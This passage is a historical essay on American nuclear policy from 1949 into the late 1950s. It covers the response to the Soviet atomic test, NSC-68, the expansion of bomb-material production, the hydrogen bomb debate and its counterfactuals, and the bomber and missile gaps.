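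The committee's staff had a draft ready by 14 September. It was mainly the military's work, and the Defense Department alone had concluded that a large increase would make the country safer. Neither the State Department nor the Atomic Energy Commission had seen evidence for that conclusion. When the commissioners discussed the draft that afternoon, they already knew of the probable Soviet test, but for secrecy the draft could mention it only cryptically. Hewlett and Duncan write that the events of the previous few days had supplied an impressive new argument for expansion. Truman approved the expansion in October.

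The test therefore did not cause the military's request, but it probably helped the request succeed. Given his doubts in July, Truman might otherwise have approved a smaller version or taken longer to approve the same one. After the test, anybody in Washington would have found it difficult to argue that the existing programme was enough. The test more directly influenced the debate over the hydrogen bomb, which began that autumn.

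The Soviet test also had a limited effect on the number of American bombs at first. The stockpile grew thirteenfold in the two years before the test, then by a factor of about two and a half in the next two, to 438 bombs. New plants took years to build, so the bombs added in 1950 and 1951 came mostly from plants and designs that the United States had before the test.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

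On 31 January 1950, the day he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. The officials who had recommended the review warned that if a hydrogen bomb worked, the pressure to build and stockpile such weapons would greatly increase. The review led in April to *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council report that begins with Truman's instructions. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting.

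Nitze's group tried to work out when the Soviet Union would become most dangerous. American intelligence agencies estimated that it would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954. For planning purposes, the group assumed that about half of these would reach their targets. A hundred bombs would seriously damage the United States, and a government able to do this by surprise might be tempted to try. The group therefore treated 1954 as the critical year and concluded that the United States and its allies needed a rapid build-up of both conventional and nuclear forces before then.

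This reasoning had weaknesses. The forecast came from intelligence agencies that had just been badly wrong about the first Soviet bomb, and the drafters acknowledged that their information was incomplete. The forecast for 1950 may already have been too high, since the Soviet Union had completed only five bombs by March of that year. Soviet bombers would also have had to fly one-way missions to attack most of the United States. But naming a year of greatest danger had a practical effect largely regardless of its accuracy, because it gave the government a deadline, which a general worry about Soviet power would not have done.

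Truman did not immediately accept the recommendations of NSC-68. The report had no cost estimates, and he was still trying to keep the military budget down. Then North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Truman approved the report's conclusions in September, and defence funding for the 1951 fiscal year rose from the $13.5 billion he had planned to more than $48 billion. Much of this went to the war in Korea and to conventional forces in Europe rather than to nuclear weapons. Nitze's group probably could not have obtained an increase near this size without the war.

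Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung's plan for an invasion. Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China in October 1949, so it is hard to tell how much the bomb mattered. If Burr is right, the test increased American military spending both by providing an argument for rearmament and by helping to bring about the Korean War, which persuaded Truman to fund it.

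The Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress* records that all existing plants in the United States operated at full capacity during 1950. Increasing production therefore required new construction, and in October of that year Congress authorised a major expansion that included the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina.

### Five billion dollars to save five years

The largest decision came in January 1952. McMahon had called for another rapid expansion the previous September, and the Joint Chiefs had responded that they needed 50% more plutonium and 150% more enriched uranium than the expansion already under way would produce. This new expansion would cost about $5 billion, more than sixteen times the estimate for new plants in Truman's 1949 letter.

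Truman discussed the proposal with his advisers on 16 January. According to the minutes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the President*, Robert Lovett, now secretary of defense, explained that the armed forces had agreed on a minimum number of weapons. They would reach it in 1965 with the existing and planned plants, or in 1960 if the government spent the $5 billion on new ones.

Lovett also argued that nuclear weapons were a bargain. He said that a ton of TNT in ordinary bombs cost $1,700, while the same explosive effect from nuclear material cost $23. Charles Wilson, who was in charge of mobilising the economy for defence, asked whether the new bombs might then replace other weapons and save a billion dollars a year. Lovett and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, agreed that some substitution was possible, which satisfied Wilson, though neither man promised the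 saving.

Wilson expected the expansion to cause shortages of copper and nickel, which would force the government to keep restricting civilian production for longer than he had planned. Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned against expecting the plants to have any worthwhile peacetime use. Nobody opposed the plan. Acheson thought a disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union was very unlikely in the years the plan covered. Truman approved the plan, comparing it to making poison gas during the war in the hope of never using it.

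The Soviet threat came up mainly as a reason for speed. Vandenberg expected both countries eventually to have enough bombs to devastate each other, after which the advantage would go to whoever could make better use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He thought the danger would come in about 1955, when the Soviet Union would be able to use them that way. But by Dean's account, the new plants would not produce results until 1957 or 1958, and only if they had very high priority. The expansion therefore could not have helped much in 1955, or in 1954, the critical year in NSC-68.

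Schwartz, who directed a study of what American nuclear weapons had cost, found that officials approved the expansions knowing that the new material would come too late to affect the fighting in Korea. The war made the spending politically possible, but the plants were meant for a longer competition with the Soviet Union.

Spending on bomb materials peaked in 1953, when the government obligated almost as much money for them as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project, including Los Alamos and the design of the bombs. Obligated means that the government had contracted to pay the money, so the actual payments were spread over a longer period. Eight years after the first bomb, the United States was committing more money to bomb material than it had in any single year of the war.

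### From new plants to 18,000 warheads

The weapons followed several years later. The table gives figures from the American government's declassified record of its stockpile.

| Year | Warheads | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1949 | 170 | 120 |
| 1950 | 299 | 129 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 328 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 719 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 1,851 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 4,953 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 6,340 |
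| 1961 | 22,229 | 3,591 |

Older estimates differ somewhat. In 1998, Schwartz gave about 1,400 warheads for 1953 and more than 24,000 for 1961. Both sets of estimates show an enormous increase in the second half of the 1950s. Between 1955 and 1960, the United States added an average of almost nine warheads a day. The stockpile grew fastest in 1960, seven years after funding for bomb materials peaked.

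Part of the explanation is that warheads were cheap once the plants existed. The government had already paid for the buildings and machinery, and leaving them idle would have saved only the running costs. The bombers and missiles were much more expensive. Schwartz found that 86% of all American spending on nuclear weapons went on delivering, controlling and targeting them and on defences against the enemy's, rather than on the explosives. Counting warheads therefore exaggerates how much of its resources the United States put into the race in the late 1950s, though it is a fair measure of how quickly the country was arming.

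Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had a financial reason to want more warheads. He hoped to deter the Soviet Union without paying for armed forces as large as its own, and nuclear weapons seemed to offer what people at the time called a "bigger bang for a buck". Most of the warheads added under him were for battlefield use, including artillery shells, land mines and bombs. Truman's government had approved the plants that made this growth possible, and the results of the 1952 expansion came during Eisenhower's second term.

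The army discovered only after deploying nuclear weapons that they were less economical than Lovett's figures implied. The early ones took many people to operate, which left fewer for other work. The army also ran war games against a nuclear-armed opponent and found that such a war would take more troops than a conventional one. A single explosion could kill or injure thousands of soldiers, so the army would need large reserves and a bigger medical corps.

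The army had been in a hurry because it was competing with the air force. The Strategic Air Command was taking a growing share of the military budget, and nuclear weapons were a way for the army to get some of it back. The navy wanted them too, and Vandenberg had already complained at the 1952 meeting about how hard it was to divide the available bombs among the three services. A larger stockpile eased this problem without anyone having to decide which service's plans mattered most. The competition would have increased the number of warheads even if the Soviet arsenal had stayed the same size, although the services would have had much less money to compete for without a Soviet threat.

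Target planning had a similar effect. Vandenberg told Truman that destroying the Soviet Union's ability to make war would take many more bombs, and that planners needed a considerable margin because they knew less about Soviet targets than they had known about German ones. Better intelligence should have reduced that margin, but it could also reveal new targets. Schwartz found that by the 1960s planners were looking for targets for the weapons they had, rather than working out how many weapons their targets required. From 1961 until the late 1980s they always had more targets than weapons, even while the stockpile was growing.

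Some of these targets were duplicates. Secrecy made the lists hard for outsiders to check, and planners sometimes aimed dozens of warheads at installations that a single warhead could have destroyed. In 1974 the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, asked for forces able to destroy 70% of the industry that the Soviet Union would need for economic recovery. Staff misread this as 70% of each factory, and nobody noticed the mistake for years. It created a requirement for perhaps several thousand extra weapons.

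Several senior officers thought that far fewer warheads would be enough. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, estimated that 720 warheads on submarines that the enemy could not find would deter the Soviet Union. The United States already had almost six times that number. Burke's estimate also favoured his own service, which was developing the submarines. General Maxwell Taylor, a former army chief of staff, wrote in 1960 that a few hundred missiles would do. The country then had about 7,000 strategic weapons, meant for striking the enemy's homeland.

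The explosive power of the American stockpile peaked that year at the equivalent of nearly 1.4 million Hiroshima bombs, much of it from hydrogen bombs. The plants kept producing more highly enriched uranium than the weapons programme could use. The United States stopped making it in 1964, when it had a huge surplus.

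## The hydrogen bomb decision and the thermonuclear race, 1949 to 1955

The hydrogen bombs in that stockpile resulted from a secret debate in Washington between September 1949 and January 1950. The idea was older than the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, discussed it over lunch in early 1942. Physicists briefly expected the fission bomb to be so simple that they could concentrate on the hydrogen bomb. That optimism soon faded, and Los Alamos gave the hydrogen bomb a low priority for the rest of the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found no Los Alamos scientist who expressed moral or strategic doubts about it in those years. In June 1945, a panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi put the hydrogen bomb first among the projects it recommended to the government.

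After the war a few people continued to work on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, with the approval of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. The United States had the only atomic bombs and did not seem to need a much bigger one in a hurry. The Soviet test changed that within weeks. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow commissioners that the time had come for a "quantum jump", and for committing talent and money on a scale comparable, if necessary, to the Manhattan Project. Teller and two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, were soon arguing for the same thing in Washington, and by mid-October Senator McMahon had joined them. At Strauss's request, the commission asked its advisers what they thought.

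### The advisory committee's report

Eight of the nine advisers met on the weekend of 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chair. Several of them changed their minds as they talked. A week earlier, Oppenheimer had thought it would be folly to oppose the Super. On the Saturday, according to David Lilienthal's diary, James Conant was flatly against it, but Fermi thought the country had to explore it, and the physicist Isidor Rabi completely disagreed with Conant. By Sunday all eight opposed a crash programme. Lilienthal and Oppenheimer both gave Conant much of the credit.

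The General Advisory Committee (1949), as the advisers were formally called, objected only to the Super, not to nuclear weapons in general. Its members wanted the commission to study building more plants, to put more effort into battlefield weapons, and to continue with the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion to make it more efficient. They warned that only a full test would show whether a design for the Super worked, but they thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to block the bomb. Herbert York, a weapons physicist, cited this estimate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* as evidence that Oppenheimer had not. York had been the first director of the country's second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California.

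Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They argued that its power was limited only by the size of bomb an aircraft could carry, so its only real advantage would be in destroying very large areas, and that using it would mean killing a vast number of civilians. They feared the radioactivity from even a few such bombs and expected the weapon to turn world opinion against the United States. The Soviet Union might build one anyway, but they wrote that an American programme would not deter it, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

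Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more flexible. The president would declare that starting such a programme was wrong and invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon either. The pledge would not need inspectors, because any country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and others could probably detect the test from outside its borders, as the Americans had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb. The United States would rely on its atomic bombs for protection if another country cheated.

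The majority thought the United States would not need a hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union had one. Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, which suggests that they disagreed, although they too wrote that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Galison and Bernstein criticise the advisers for leaving the question unresolved, and for not explaining why, after approving slow work on the Super for more than two years, they now wanted none. Part of the explanation may be that the advisers had only a weekend to deliberate, and that Strauss and his allies had turned a minor research project into a demand for a crash programme.

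Oppenheimer also had a more hopeful argument. Alvarez remembered him saying at lunch that weekend that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Oppenheimer never gave solid reasons for believing this. The committee's case did not depend on it, since the point about retaliating with atomic bombs would hold even if the Soviets went ahead.

### The case for building it

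The five commissioners split three to two, but they agreed on most of the facts. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their joint memorandum with a statement of his own. The commissioners expected the bomb to take at least three years and thought the Soviets could probably develop one in about the same time. It might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with putting the same effort into fission bombs. They also reported a possibility that about ten such bombs would dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, and hoped to have a tentative answer soon. They wrote that the arms race would intensify "in a new way" if both countries went ahead.

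Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against the bomb. Lilienthal thought Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap solution to their security problems, and that a bigger weapon would strengthen the illusion. Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly without having any good effect on the Kremlin. But even Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners in favour, recommended building the bomb only if a secret American approach to Moscow about controlling weapons of mass destruction failed or looked unpromising, and the government never made that approach.

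McMahon attacked the moral argument in a letter to Truman on 21 November. He wrote that one hydrogen bomb might scorch 1,000 square miles but that 143 fission bombs could do the same, and he saw no ethical difference between destroying an area in an hour and destroying it over several weeks. He compared disarming by example to appeasement. Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. In January they added that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake, and estimated that finding out whether the bomb would work would cost $100 million to $200 million.

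The military benefits were less clear than this confidence suggests. Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon official who dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted in mid-November that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use the bomb. Lee DuBridge, one of the six advisers who wanted to renounce it, tried to calculate what it would add. The area that a bomb destroys grows with its energy raised to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area:

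1,000^(2/3) = 100

DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Making one Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed. His inputs were guesses, since nobody had a design, and the Joint Chiefs were more optimistic about the weapon's efficiency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), Teller told McMahon that nobody could assess the military implications without knowing more about the weapon. This was a fair point, but the same argument could justify developing almost anything.

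Strauss's case relied much less on what the bomb could do. In a written exchange with Smyth, he asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could risk not having one, and Smyth wrote, "I don't know". Anyone who answered yes to the first two questions found it difficult to argue against building the bomb, even without believing that it was useful.

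### From a feasibility study to an all-out programme

Truman wanted to decide on the hydrogen bomb before public debate began. A senator let the secret slip on television in early November, and after the *Washington Post* reported it on the 18th, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the subject. He asked Dean Acheson, Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. The three men met only twice. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer privately, but reportedly could not understand how anyone would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". By 19 January Truman had already told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' paper made sense to him.

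The three men brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who examined the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982, traced this account to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. The exact words are therefore second-hand, though they fit the Joint Chiefs' reasoning. Truman asked only whether the Soviets were able to build the bomb, but Acheson's advisers had agreed that they had to assume the Soviets were going ahead. They were right, whereas Roosevelt had been wrong to make a similar assumption about Germany.

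The decision that day was narrower than most people thought. In his letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) directed the Atomic Energy Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb) was technically feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to state explicitly that production would be decided later, but he dropped this when Johnson objected. In public, Truman said only that the commission would "continue" its work on all types of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb, but the *New York Times* reported that he had ordered the bomb built.

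On 1 February Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had been spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946, and several officials feared that he had given away something vital. Oppenheimer doubted it, because the Americans had known little of value about the weapon at the time. On 10 March, less than six weeks after learning about Fuchs, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production without waiting to find out whether the bomb would work. Scientists had made no breakthrough in the meantime. The government moved from studying whether the weapon was possible to committing itself to making it because it was more frightened. Galison and Bernstein attribute the order to the Fuchs case and to a gloomy new military assessment of what bombing the Soviet Union with atomic weapons would achieve.

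The public, which did not know about the order of 10 March, was instead moving toward negotiating first. At the end of January Americans were almost evenly divided over whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb or seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. In March 68% wanted to seek international control first and 23% did not, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

### Racing without a design

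Nobody in the United States knew how to build a hydrogen bomb when Truman gave either order. In 1950, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, showed that Teller's original idea probably would not work. It also needed growing amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the commission would have to make in reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium. Dean told Congress in November that the country might have to give up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs to get one hydrogen bomb. That autumn Teller told the advisory committee that the prospects might improve once some uncertainties in the calculations were resolved, and complained that Los Alamos had too few people. The commission's official history concludes that he had no new ideas.

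Los Alamos also had trouble finding physicists. Hans Bethe, who had led its theoretical work during the war, wrote in February 1950 that developing the weapon was morally wrong and unwise. John Wheeler, who joined the project and later set up a branch of it at Princeton, tried to recruit his former student Richard Feynman in March 1951, telling him there was at least a 40% chance of war by September. Feynman declined. The Korean War changed other people's minds. Bethe agreed to consult after it started, though he still hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

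In March 1951 Teller and Ulam wrote a secret report proposing a different approach to the hydrogen bomb, which removed many of the obstacles. A test that May showed that a fusion reaction could take place under favourable conditions. According to Teller, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new idea at a meeting in Princeton in June. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet", and said that when you see something like that, you do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Bethe joined the work in earnest. He had always said he would support it if the Soviets might get the bomb first, and he could no longer hope that the bomb was physically impossible.

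This history suggests that scientists would not have stopped the atomic bomb just by raising moral objections earlier. Hardly any of them challenged it before Germany's defeat, but many leading American physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one. They may have delayed it by discouraging others from joining the work, but most of the opposition among scientists with access to the work disappeared once a good design existed.

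Progress also made the Defense Department more anxious. In 1952 William Foster, the acting secretary of defense, wrote a memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, asking for a larger effort now that the bomb looked likely to succeed. He argued that the United States had to assume that the Soviets "may be as far along as we are", and that it would be disastrous if they were first to have about a hundred such weapons. Foster had no direct evidence that the Soviets were level, and they were actually behind. By his reasoning, any American success was a reason to speed up, because the Soviets might have had the same success.

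### The proposal to postpone the first test

In April 1952 Acheson appointed a panel to advise the State Department on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the other members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested offering not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. The United States would not need to inspect Soviet territory to check that they were keeping their word. Bush presented this only as an example of the kind of offer that might work, but it was essentially what Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949.

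John Ferguson, a State Department official, replied that an agreement without inspection would weaken the American argument that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament plan. The United States had held to this principle since the Baruch Plan because it did not trust the Soviet Union, but the proposal Ferguson was arguing against required very little trust.

The panel developed the idea into a case for postponing the first full test, which the Atomic Energy Commission had scheduled for 1 November. Its members argued that a successful test would show the Soviets that a hydrogen bomb was possible and give them an urgent reason to match it, and that the radioactive debris might give them clues about the design. The United States and its allies also had more large cities suitable as targets for such a weapon than the Soviet Union did. The members thought the American lead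 in atomic bombs was big enough to make waiting safe. Bush took the argument to Acheson in person, adding that it was wrong to present a newly elected president with a more dangerous world just before he took office.

Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, advised Acheson against a test ban. He expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up on design work and then break it by testing. A ban would have let both countries continue their calculations, and the country that was behind had more to gain from a pause. Nitze also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside the Soviet Union. He thought that having the hydrogen bomb first might frighten the Soviets into accepting disarmament, but they showed no sign of this afterwards.

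Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. He wanted to delay the test by a few days to keep it out of the presidential election, but the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers thought even that delay too wasteful.

### The tests

The test took place on schedule at Eniwetok and destroyed the island where the device stood. The table lists the main tests of the next three years, with yields in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The Soviet yields are those historians now usually give.

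| Date | Country | Yield (megatons) | What it was |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 | First true hydrogen device, too large to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | 0.5 | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 | Bomb that got part of its energy from fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
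| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

The first device was almost 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was the size of a house. The Castle Bravo test in March 1954 produced a far more powerful explosion than the device's designers had expected.

The Soviet government announced the August 1953 test as a hydrogen bomb, and people still disagree about whether it was one. York thought it was not. The device used a large amount of fission fuel to ignite a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and could not be scaled up as the American device could. Its yield was slightly below that of the big fission bomb the Americans had tested nine months earlier. But the Soviets could have turned it into a practical weapon fairly easily, which was not true of the house-sized American device. For a few months, the Soviet design was less advanced but closer to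 a usable bomb, though the Americans could have used their large fission bomb for most of the same purposes.

By York's stricter definition, the Soviet Union was three years behind the first American test and twenty months behind the first American bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Soviets had taken slightly more than four years to match the Trinity test. The American lead was therefore shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb, but Strauss had been wrong to fear in 1949 that the Soviets might already be ahead.

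### Could the United States have waited?

York tried to work out how dangerous it would have been to follow the advisory committee's advice. He assumed the United States would have renounced the Super in 1950 while continuing to improve its fission bombs, and that the Soviets would have ignored this restraint. In his worst plausible case, they would still have tested their partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Americans would have detected the first test at once and started a crash programme.

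York calculated that if that programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested a hydrogen bomb in about April 1956. He expected it to go faster, because by 1953 scientists had much better computers, more theoretical work and results from the booster tests. He therefore put the test between September 1955 and April 1956, so the Soviets might have been ahead by a few months at most. A gap of this size would have mattered little, because turning a successful test into a large number of weapons takes years. The United States would also still have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

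York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, or even later, without the American test of 1952 to show them that a much better design existed. This part of his argument is weaker. He suggested they might have learned something useful from the test's debris, but historians have since disputed this, and Soviet equipment for collecting and analysing debris was probably not good enough. The size of the explosion may still have encouraged them to look for a new approach. The archives show that they found one, but not how much longer they would have needed without the American example.

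Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it ignored politics. A president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage, even if the country was in no danger. Bundy therefore thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but complained that nobody gave him a third, which was to propose a ban on thermonuclear tests while continuing theoretical research. Both countries could have monitored the ban from outside, but the opportunity would last only until the first test. No official studied the idea for Truman's advisers, and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further.

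Bundy had been the executive secretary of Oppenheimer's 1952 panel, so he was defending a position he had some part in. But he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, or that an agreement would have lasted. York put the chance of avoiding the hydrogen bomb altogether at much less than even, but he thought avoiding it was worth a small risk.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a famous dissident, was more pessimistic than either of them. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the new weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. He believed they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov had worked on theoretical studies of the hydrogen bomb since 1948, so he knew the Soviet programme well. But he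 was still a junior scientist in 1949 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view of how Stalin would have reacted is an informed judgement.

The dates partly support Sakharov. Soviet scientists were studying the hydrogen bomb well before Truman's announcement, and York found that both countries made it a high priority in late 1949 or early 1950. Truman's decision therefore cannot have started the Soviet programme, though it may have sped it up. The early Soviet work is hard to reconcile with what Oppenheimer told Alvarez at lunch. It also makes the majority's hope of limiting the weapon by example look unrealistic, but it doesn't affect their argument that the United States could safely do without one.

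Sakharov's objection applies less to a mutual ban on testing. Such a ban would not have required Stalin to respect American restraint or the Americans to trust his promises. He could have signed it and let his physicists keep working, and the United States would have found out if they tested a bomb. Stalin might well have refused, or accepted the ban only until his bomb was ready. Archives cannot settle whether he would have agreed, because neither government ever proposed a ban to the other. The 1952 proposal is perhaps the more interesting missed chance, since Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test that the panel had wanted to postpone. But by then Soviet scientists were only five months from testing their own bomb, which his successors would have had to give up.

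### The second breakthrough as the new goal

The atomic bomb made a race for the hydrogen bomb possible, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to ignite it. While the Americans had the only atomic bombs, they could leave work on the hydrogen bomb to a few theorists. The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 gave them a reason to want a better weapon. The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviets, and the advisory committee thought this was enough. Strauss and Teller disagreed, because a lead in numbers would matter less as the Soviet stockpile grew. They wanted the United States to once again have a type of weapon that the Soviets lacked.

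The first race had also left the United States with the organisations it needed for another. By 1949 the country had a weapons laboratory, an Atomic Energy Commission, and a congressional committee whose chairman wanted a bigger bomb. Truman gave his all-out order five months after Strauss's memorandum, whereas Roosevelt had taken more than three years after Szilard's warning to approve the full wartime effort.

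The work then went about as fast as it had during the war. The United States took 34 months to get from its major commitment in September 1942 to the Trinity test, and 33 months from Truman's January directive to the first hydrogen explosion, although it had no workable design for more than a year of that time. The effort was probably smaller. The Joint Chiefs' estimate for finding out whether the bomb worked was at most about a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost, and Strauss complained that the hydrogen bomb never received the same commitment. Much of the saving came from plants and laboratories that already existed, so the lower cost does not necessarily mean that the government was less determined.

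The Americans' success did not make them feel safer in the race. In December 1952, a month after the Eniwetok test, Strauss told the congressional committee that the test did not mean the United States had any lead over the Soviet Union in thermonuclear weapons. Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, had by then replaced Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. After the Soviet test of August 1953, he wrote to Strauss that it was not safe to assume the Soviets were progressing more slowly than the Americans, and that in a few years they might be equal or ahead.

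## The missile gap and the missile buildup, 1957 to 1972

By the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and the competition shifted to how to deliver them. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that sends a warhead through space to another continent in about half an hour.

Bombers already endangered cities, and missiles now endangered the bombers too. At the end of 1957 the United States had about 1,600 bombers for striking the Soviet homeland and no long-range missiles, according to Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990). In September of that year, an Air Force panel warned that by 1963 the Soviet Union might be able to aim three missiles at every Strategic Air Command base. It could then start a war with little fear of major retaliation. The Soviet Union had more reason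 to worry, since it had only 28 bombers for striking the United States and did not keep them ready to take off. Either government might be tempted to strike first if it thought it would lose its weapons by waiting.

Neither country could stop a missile in flight. In 1953 the United States had decided to build a line of radars across the Arctic to detect bombers, and it finished most of the work by 1960, as bombers were ceasing to be the main worry. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how the government then cut back its warning systems against bombers and began building radars to detect missiles. The new radars could only give warning, so the Strategic Air Command kept a growing share of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes.

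In 1958 the army wanted to deploy an interceptor called Nike Zeus. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, refused to pay for production without "general confirmatory indications that we know what we are doing" (quoted in Schwartz). DDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), a review by the Pentagon's research office, put spending on missile defence at about $2.4 billion by mid-1961. That was more than the Manhattan Project had cost, without adjusting for inflation.

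### The bomber gap

American intelligence had recently made a large mistake about Soviet bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. At an air show in July 1955, American attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that could potentially reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many as it was flying. Air Force analysts estimated the Bison factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, then assumed two shifts of workers and a second factory that did not yet exist. The official estimate for 1956 was that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

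Edward Proctor's group of economists at the CIA found the error by reading the bombers' tail numbers the way they usually read serial numbers to trace Soviet goods. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown over the air show twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

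At the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had 104 long-range bombers and the United States had 1,515. Schwartz argues that alarm over a supposed "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favour had widened the American lead.

The correction barely changed American beliefs about Soviet intentions. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a force big enough to destroy a long list of American targets, and that this would take about 500 bombers. When the Soviet Union did not build that many, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

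### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which showed the public how powerful Soviet rockets were. A month later a committee of outside experts, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, gave President Eisenhower a secret report. The committee warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground, though it did not know how little evidence lay behind the official forecasts. It recommended more missiles, better protection for the bombers and a large programme of fallout shelters. Eisenhower adopted only some of these recommendations, but newspapers soon learned what was in the report.

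The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) identifies a December 1957 estimate as the worst of these forecasts. It projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960. In the 1958 missile estimate, included in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* documents, analysts repeated an earlier judgement that the Soviet Union did not intend to start a general war. But the Air Force and its supporters were more worried about what the Soviet Union would be able to do.

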